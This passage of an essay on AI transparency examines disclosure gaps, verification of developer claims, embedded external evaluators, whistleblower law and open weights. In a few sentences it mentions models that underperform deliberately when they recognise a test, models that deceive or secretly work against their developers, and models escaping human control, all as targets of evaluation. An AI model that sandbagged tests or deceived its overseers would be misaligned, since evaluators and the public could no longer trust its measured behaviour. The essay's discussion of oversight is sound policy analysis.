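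The experiment can't show which part of the longer notice made the difference, and the researchers deliberately chose policies on which people had been easy to persuade. Being harder to persuade also doesn't mean that people decided better. The chatbot had instructions to use facts and evidence, so some people may have dismissed arguments they should have accepted. But they at least knew someone was trying to persuade them, which is a good reason to check what the chatbot told them.

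The two results fit together fairly well. A better layout helps when the document contains what readers need, but no layout can help them if the document contains only what they already know.

### Does disclosure have to change what developers do?

Even when a developer publishes the right fact and everyone who needs it understands it, the developer may carry on as before. Shen and colleagues call the distance between complying with a disclosure rule and achieving its purpose the "outcome gap" or "impact gap". They say it can arise because readers don't understand the information, because they have no alternative to switch to, or because the pressure they put on companies produces the wrong response.

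Even full disclosure of training data may not help a customer choose between models. Most developers train their models on as much of the internet as they can get, so a customer who objects to the use of copyrighted books may learn that every good model was trained on them.

Companies can respond to a disclosure requirement in ways that don't help readers, as happened with food labels. After the United States began requiring companies to declare sesame as an allergen, more products listed it as an ingredient. Shen and colleagues attribute this to companies being less likely to be penalized for reporting too much than too little. People with a sesame allergy had more labels to read and fewer foods to choose from. An AI developer could similarly state that any of its datasets might contain personal information, which would protect the company but wouldn't help anyone avoid the datasets that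 do.

Disclosure can count as transparency even if it doesn't change conduct. Many disclosure laws do aim to change conduct, and Fung and colleagues' chain reaction ends with companies behaving differently. A law that never achieves this may not be worth keeping.

But transparency can succeed even when accountability fails. If every pharmacist learns about the problem with pounds and converts the weights, Fennick's disclosure has worked for them, even if Fennick never repairs the model. If a regulator reads the same disclosure, understands that children are at risk and does nothing, she can't blame Fennick for failing to inform her. Either she failed, or the legislature did by giving her no power to act. A complaint that Fennick is opaque would go to the wrong people, who might demand another document instead of a repair.

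A disclosure rule can also improve conduct when no reader understands what is disclosed. Ben-Shahar and Schneider point out that a restaurant may clean its kitchen to get a better grade, which benefits even diners who don't look at the card. Fennick might likewise fix its model the week before publishing the test results, to avoid embarrassment. That would be a very good effect of the rule, but it wouldn't make an unreadable file any more meaningful to pharmacists.

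People's behavior after a disclosure is still useful evidence. If Fennick publishes its warning and pharmacists keep entering weights in pounds, they probably have not seen it or have not understood it, and Fennick should find out which. The evidence is weaker when readers have no alternative, because they may understand the disclosure but be unable to act on it.

### Reading on the public's behalf

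Most people will never read a system card, and they shouldn't be expected to. Shen and colleagues think a complete account of a model's training data would overwhelm ordinary consumers. They want disclosure rules to serve intermediaries, such as journalists, academics and non-profit groups, who can turn the details into something consumers can use. The American Prospect's review of *Full Disclosure* gives the press and citizen groups the similar role of finding failures in what companies disclose and pushing for improvements.

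This greatly weakens the objection about overload. A detailed technical file can be meaningful to the public indirectly, as long as somebody competent reads it and passes on what matters. It also means one document doesn't have to suit everyone. Fennick could publish all 1,000 test questions for laboratories and a one-line warning for pharmacists. If it published only the warning, laboratories couldn't examine the questions, and pharmacists would lose the help of the people most likely to notice what Fennick had missed.

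Besides neglecting little-known developers such as Fennick, intermediaries can make mistakes or exaggerate, and most readers can't tell when they do. A chatbot can do some of an intermediary's work for almost nothing, but a customer who asks Fennick's own model to explain Fennick's test results isn't getting independent advice.

Intermediaries also can't supply facts that the developer has left out, so they can't close the specification gap. They help most when the information is there but hard to understand, because they can explain a difficult table or find an alarming result in a long appendix. But if a developer reveals only that its training data includes 5 million books, a journalist can't work out from that whether the novelist's book is one of them.

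## Does an unverifiable disclosure count as transparency?

Suppose Fennick and a rival each announce that their dosing models gave an unsafe answer to 60 of 1,000 questions. Fennick is telling the truth, but the rival's staff counted 100 unsafe answers and left out 40 of them. The two announcements are equally public, prominent, direct and easy to understand, so a pharmacist who reads both cannot tell which is true.

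The rival clearly isn't being transparent about its error rate. It doesn't meet Michener and Bersch's definition, and even people who equate transparency with release can fault it for withholding the real figure. Transparency therefore requires truth on almost any account.

Fennick's case is harder because its readers now believe something true. If a laboratory confirmed the figure next year, it would be odd to say that Fennick became transparent only then, so being open to checking seems to be a separate requirement from transparency. But both companies gain from reporting a low figure, so their word alone is a weak reason to believe either of them. Fennick may be transparent, but outsiders cannot know this until someone can check its figure.

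### Half the vitamin labels were wrong

Campaigners often want AI disclosures to work like nutrition labels. Shen and colleagues point out that American regulators have mostly left food companies to check their own labels. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found from random samples that 48% of products misstated how much vitamin A and C they contained. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture, which share responsibility for food labels, both gave up verifying them by random sampling. From 1998 to 2008 the FDA obtained only two court injunctions for misleading labelling, in a market with hundreds of thousands of claims.

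A shopper who relied on these labels would have been wrong about the vitamins in 48% of the products. The companies weren't necessarily lying, since an honest label can become wrong when, for example, vitamin C breaks down in storage. The FDA also has milder tools than injunctions, such as warning letters.

Federal law lets competitors, but not consumers, sue over misleading labels. Shen and colleagues use the juice company POM Wonderful's suit against Coca-Cola over a pomegranate drink as an example. The Supreme Court allowed the case to go ahead, but a jury later sided with Coca-Cola, so the paper wrongly describes the suit as successful.

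Food is also much easier to check than a foundation model. Anyone can buy a carton of juice and pay a laboratory to measure the vitamin C, but buying access to a model doesn't give the customer its training data.

### Who can punish a false summary?

Shen and colleagues call the difference between what a law requires companies to disclose and what anyone ensures they disclose accurately the "enforcement gap." They think the gap is wider in California than in Europe.

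Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. The Act gives individuals no explicit right to sue.

California's training-data law, AB 2013, doesn't assign enforcement to any agency. The state's Attorney General can probably sue under a general law on unfair competition, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Private individuals can sue under the same law, but only if the missing disclosure cost them money. The novelist who wants to know about her book would have to show that she lost money because of the missing disclosure, not because the developer used her book. Even if she won, she could get only a court order or restitution.

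She would usually do better to sue for copyright infringement, but she would need evidence that the developer used her book. An honest training data summary might provide that evidence, so full disclosure can expose a developer to much more liability than silence. The $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay to settle its copyright case equals California's maximum penalty for 600,000 violations. The comparison is rough, because a court could count violations in several ways and most copyright claims are worth far less. Still, Shen and colleagues think that a developer could rationally decide to break the disclosure law.

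They recommend that legislators put one agency in charge, give it enough money and staff, and make penalties proportional to the violation. Legislators could also forbid people from using these disclosures as evidence in copyright cases. That would make honesty less risky for developers, but it would take away much of what the novelist hoped to gain.

Even a well-funded and determined agency can only verify a disclosure that could turn out to be false. OpenAI's California summary mentions "data that may be protected by copyright", and no discovery about the data could contradict that. The Attorney General could argue that the wording is too vague to comply with the law, but not that it is untrue. If OpenAI had written that it licensed all its photographs, a single photographer whose work it used without a licence could prove it wrong.

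### What a model gives away about its data

Outsiders can sometimes learn about training data by questioning the model, but Shen and colleagues explain why both positive and negative results are unreliable. A model can memorise a passage without ever repeating it, so a novelist can't conclude much if the model fails to continue her first chapter. A model can also reproduce a passage word for word without having trained on that exact text, by piecing it together from fragments and similar writing.

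Website owners can improve their chances of finding out whether a model was trained on their site by planting a "canary", a piece of text that exists nowhere else. The owner of the gardening forum could post a made-up fact about an imaginary cabbage. If a later model repeated the fact, its developer had almost certainly trained it on her forum or on a site that had copied from it. If the model didn't repeat it, she would learn very little. The method also can't help with posts that developers copied before she planted the canary.

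Some facts leave no trace in the model. Nobody can tell from a model's answers whether the developer got people's consent before using their data, or how much it paid the workers who labelled the data. Shen and colleagues think that checks on a developer's claims about such facts may have to start with complaints from people who know the truth, such as the workers.

Cryptography might eventually allow stronger checks. Before training, a developer could publish a digital fingerprint of its dataset, so that any later change to the data could be detected. The developer would then have to prove, without making the data public, that every step of training used only that data. Researchers are still working on how to do this for large models. The method also depends on exact matches, so a copy of a novel with a few words changed would have a different fingerprint.

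### Repeating the developer's test

Claims about how a model behaves are easier to check because outsiders can run the model. But Wan and colleagues found that companies often publish too little about their tests for anyone to repeat them exactly.

Repeating the test exactly would catch some false figures but not others. If the rival's staff deleted 40 unsafe answers but left the questions in the published list, a laboratory that ran the whole list would find about 100 unsafe answers. If they also deleted the questions, the laboratory would find 60 and confirm a misleading result.

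To catch the more careful deception, the laboratory has to write enough questions of its own. The rival originally asked 1,040 questions, so its model's true error rate was about 9.6% rather than 6%. With 50 new questions of the same kind, the laboratory should expect about five unsafe answers instead of three, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 200, it should expect about 19 instead of 12. If the true rate were 6%, a result of 19 or more would happen only about 3 or 4 times in 100, so the laboratory would have good reason to question the rival.

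If evaluators publish their test questions, later models may train on them. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that evaluators therefore have secrets to protect, just as developers do. One solution is to hide the questions from the developer as well. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which Google could not see an outside evaluator's prompts. Because the prompts were secret, Google couldn't prepare its model for them, but readers couldn't judge them either. Evaluators can reduce this problem by publishing questions once they have replaced them.

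Outside testers also depend on the company whose model they test. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, which reviews the policies of seven major AI companies, notes that a company can restrict a researcher's account or block certain requests. Customers who test a closed model have to trust that they are testing the version the developer described.

A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it used AI to review the model's written reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance, and concluded that this was unlikely. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" also made METR more confident that the results weren't misleading. So even this outside evaluation relied partly on what OpenAI told METR. Specific answers are still better than a general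 assurance, because it's easier to expose a false answer to a specific question.

Finally, an accurate score may not support the claim a company bases on it. In *Validating Claims About AI*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) tell policymakers to ask whether what a company tested matches what it claims. They show how people use results on GPQA, a respected set of science questions, to support inflated claims about reasoning. Repeating the test wouldn't justify those claims. If Fennick tested its model only on common medicines and then called it safe for children, a laboratory could confirm the score, but the claim could still be false.

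### Can anyone audit a claim that risk is low?

An auditor compares what a company does with a standard. AVERI, an institute that Miles Brundage launched in January 2026 after leaving OpenAI, wants to bring audits to frontier AI. In its founding framework, which has four "AI Assurance Levels", AVERI argues that credible audits need deep, secure access to non-public information. MINT Research expects such access to become a legal obligation, and notes that AVERI endorsed the Illinois bill that became SB 315.

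Access doesn't give an auditor a standard to apply. Accountants have detailed rules for what counts as revenue, but nobody has comparable rules for judging whether a developer has made its models unlikely enough to escape human control. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) therefore thinks that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. She argues that companies' claims about this risk are too general to cleanly prove or disprove, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions.

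Cotra would rather have outside investigators produce much more evidence and publish as much of it as they can. She gives three reasons. Rival companies mostly learn about one another's safety methods from public documents, because sharing details privately is socially and legally difficult. Scientists outside the companies could help set standards, and they have less to gain from rapid progress. Other researchers could also judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one.

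Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published five days later, instead proposes that evaluators check whether developers' safety claims are true and publish the results. Apollo studies whether models secretly work against their developers.

Which approach works better depends on the claim. "Our software monitors every copy of the model that our staff use" is precise enough for Apollo's method, since an evaluator can look for a copy that nobody monitors. "The risk of catastrophe is low" is not precise enough, because two competent evaluators could disagree about the same evidence. Apollo's method might lead developers to make more claims as precise as the first, which would partly address Cotra's complaint. But a developer could also choose claims that would easily pass evaluation and say nothing about a danger it hadn't investigated.

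An evaluator can sometimes find a mistake without a settled standard. METR only had to follow the argument in Anthropic's February 2026 report on automated research to conclude that the report didn't adequately support its own conclusion. METR then expected Anthropic to revise the public version in line with changes the two had already discussed.

Cotra, who works at METR, admits that her ideal is hard to meet. When METR investigated a security incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, it described its methods but didn't publish its prompts or code. Readers also still have to trust that evaluators aren't lying about what they saw, but they no longer have to trust the evaluators' judgement, which matters more when experts disagree about what the evidence means. METR fell well short of this ideal in November, when Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind its assessment of AI research.

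### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with the same kind of access as employees. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that testing only the finished model would miss some of the worst dangers, which could arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release. Many of these dangers also depend on the company's procedures, such as how it responds when a model does something alarming. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion because it wanted to do the work itself, but the argument doesn't depend on who makes it.

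On 18 September a coalition of evaluation groups published an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). More than 100 people signed it, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. They set five conditions:

- Independence: AI companies don't own or govern the evaluators, have no other significant business with them, and never make payment depend on the findings.
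- Different viewpoints: each company admits several organisations with different expertise and lets them report their disagreements.
- Transparency: evaluators can publish their methods, findings, evidence and terms of access, and any redactions are temporary and protect only a few critical interests.
- Protection from retaliation: evaluators keep their funding, and don't face lawsuits, when their findings are unflattering.
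- Access: evaluators can see and use what senior employees doing the same work can, except for sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

The signatories accept intellectual property as one reason for redaction, so Anthropic could argue that its redactions of METR's November report met that part of the third condition. The time limit is harder to meet because a company that removed evidence to protect its lead would eventually have to let METR publish it.

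The companies have kept their promises to different degrees. Boero (2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*) reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions but can still require some redactions. On 16 November, OpenAI announced its own pilot with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is sending six people for four months. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).

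NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that the pilot falls short of the pledge but welcomes it because nobody forced OpenAI to do it.

A narrow review can still be useful if readers know how narrow it is. In six weeks Transluce might discover that one of OpenAI's tests is bad at detecting deception, but it couldn't show that OpenAI's models are honest. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), OpenAI has agreed that Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Without that right, an evaluator's presence could reassure people about things the evaluator never examined.

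Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, doubts that the evaluators are as independent as their letter requires. He argues that many belong to a much larger network of organisations that has grown on money from effective altruism, a movement whose donors have funded much work on catastrophic risks from AI. For example, a METR board member was a founding adviser to Transluce. The head of another organisation in the coalition used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Bak-Coleman isn't neutral either, since he dismisses claims that AI is poised to destroy humanity as "crank claims".

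This shared funding seems unlikely to make evaluators play down catastrophic risks, since their donors worry about those risks more than most people do. But it could affect which questions they ask. Evaluators who mainly fear a loss of human control might never check the medicine doses a model recommends for children. Agreement among four such evaluators may also be less reassuring than agreement among four with separate backgrounds. The letter's condition about different viewpoints addresses this, but only if companies look for evaluators outside the network.

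### Whistleblowers and fines

Evaluators can examine only what they find or what a company shows them. If the rival's staff deleted the 40 unsafe answers before any evaluator arrived, an employee who saw the original count may be the only person able to reveal it. Whistleblowers are most useful for exposing deliberate deception like this. They can't provide routine checks, because a company with no whistleblowers may have nothing to hide or may have frightened its staff. An employee may also have seen only part of what happened, so someone usually has to confirm their account with documents.

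California's SB 53 protects employees who work on safety incidents if they report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. It also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Large developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for them.

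A fine deters a company only if it expects to get caught. If a false statement has a 2% chance of leading to a $1 million fine, the expected cost is $20,000, which is trivial for a company with annual revenue above $500 million. Damage to its reputation could cost it far more, but that also depends on someone discovering that the statement is false.

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law provides no systematic way to find out whether disclosures are false, so enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. The group opposed adopting SB 53 nationally and had reason to stress its weaknesses, but a law can clearly punish false statements without providing a routine way to detect them.

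In their November 2026 report for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer and colleagues are more hopeful. They see SB 53 as a way out of a dilemma in which governments may lock in bad policies if they act too early and leave people unprotected if they wait. The law is meant to produce evidence for better rules later. They recommend that California strengthen its system for evaluating models, make sure companies report enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that can fully automate AI research. They also discuss practical choices, such as which companies the law should cover, how detailed safety frameworks should be, and which incident reports officials should deal with first.

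These recommendations largely concede the critics' point, since California wouldn't need to build its ability to evaluate models if it could already verify what companies tell it. The choice of how much detail to require may matter most. A promise of "appropriate testing" is almost impossible to break, but an inspector can check whether a company kept a promise to test every new model for 200 hours.

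California will also have to find inspectors who know the industry but don't depend on it. One of the Carnegie report's contributors has since joined the state office that receives incident reports, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. The report discloses these moves, so readers can at least take them into account.

### Do open weights settle the matter?

A developer could avoid many of these problems by letting everyone download the model. A hospital could then test Fennick's model on its own computers with confidential questions. Fennick couldn't see the questions, block the hospital's account or replace the model during the test.

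In their EleutherAI critique, Lambert and his co-authors objected that weights and training data accounted for only 3 of the 100 points in the 2023 transparency index, even though outsiders without access to them must take many of a developer's claims on trust. The index team replied that releasing weights helped a developer earn points on six indicators. The critics then found that GPT-4, a closed model, had earned five of those six. The critics didn't claim that releasing weights and data would answer every question, and the weights alone leave a great deal hidden.

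| Question | What someone with only the weights can find out |
|---|---|
| Does the model give unsafe doses when the weight is in pounds? | The answer, by testing it |
| Does the model refuse dangerous requests less often in Swahili than in English? | The answer, by testing it |
| How much computation did training take? | The number of parameters, but not the number of training tokens needed for the estimate |
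| Did the developer train the model on a particular novel? | Sometimes a strong hint, but never a reliable "no" |
| What did the developer pay the people who labelled the data? | Nothing |
| Who uses the model, and for what? | Nothing |

In the 2025 index, developers with open weights varied widely in how much they disclosed. The five of them averaged 50, compared with about 35 for the eight companies with closed models, but IBM and AI21 Labs account for the whole advantage. Those two averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, the most influential of the five, averaged only 30, below the average for closed companies.

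These scores show that a developer can release its weights and still disclose very little else. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) notes that Meta released no technical report for Llama 4, and that DeepSeek and Alibaba disclosed none of the key information about their models' environmental impact. The index team therefore calls a model "open" if its weights are public, and a company "transparent" if it discloses significant information about its practices. The scores can't show how valuable open weights are, because the index gives only one point for them.

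With access to the training data, outsiders could check many claims that they can't check with the weights. In 2025 IBM was the only company in the index that gave outsiders such as auditors that access, and the only one that described its data well enough for other researchers to recreate it. An auditor could search the data for the novelist's book, but would still need payroll records to check what the workers earned.

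Weights may also give the wrong impression of the product that people use, because a developer's online service can add filters, instructions and other models to the released model. Suppose Fennick releases its weights, and its website converts pounds to kilograms before passing the figures to the model. A laboratory that tested the weights would correctly report dangerous errors that pharmacists using the website would never encounter. Fennick could also add an instruction to its website that made the doses worse, and nobody could discover this by testing the weights.
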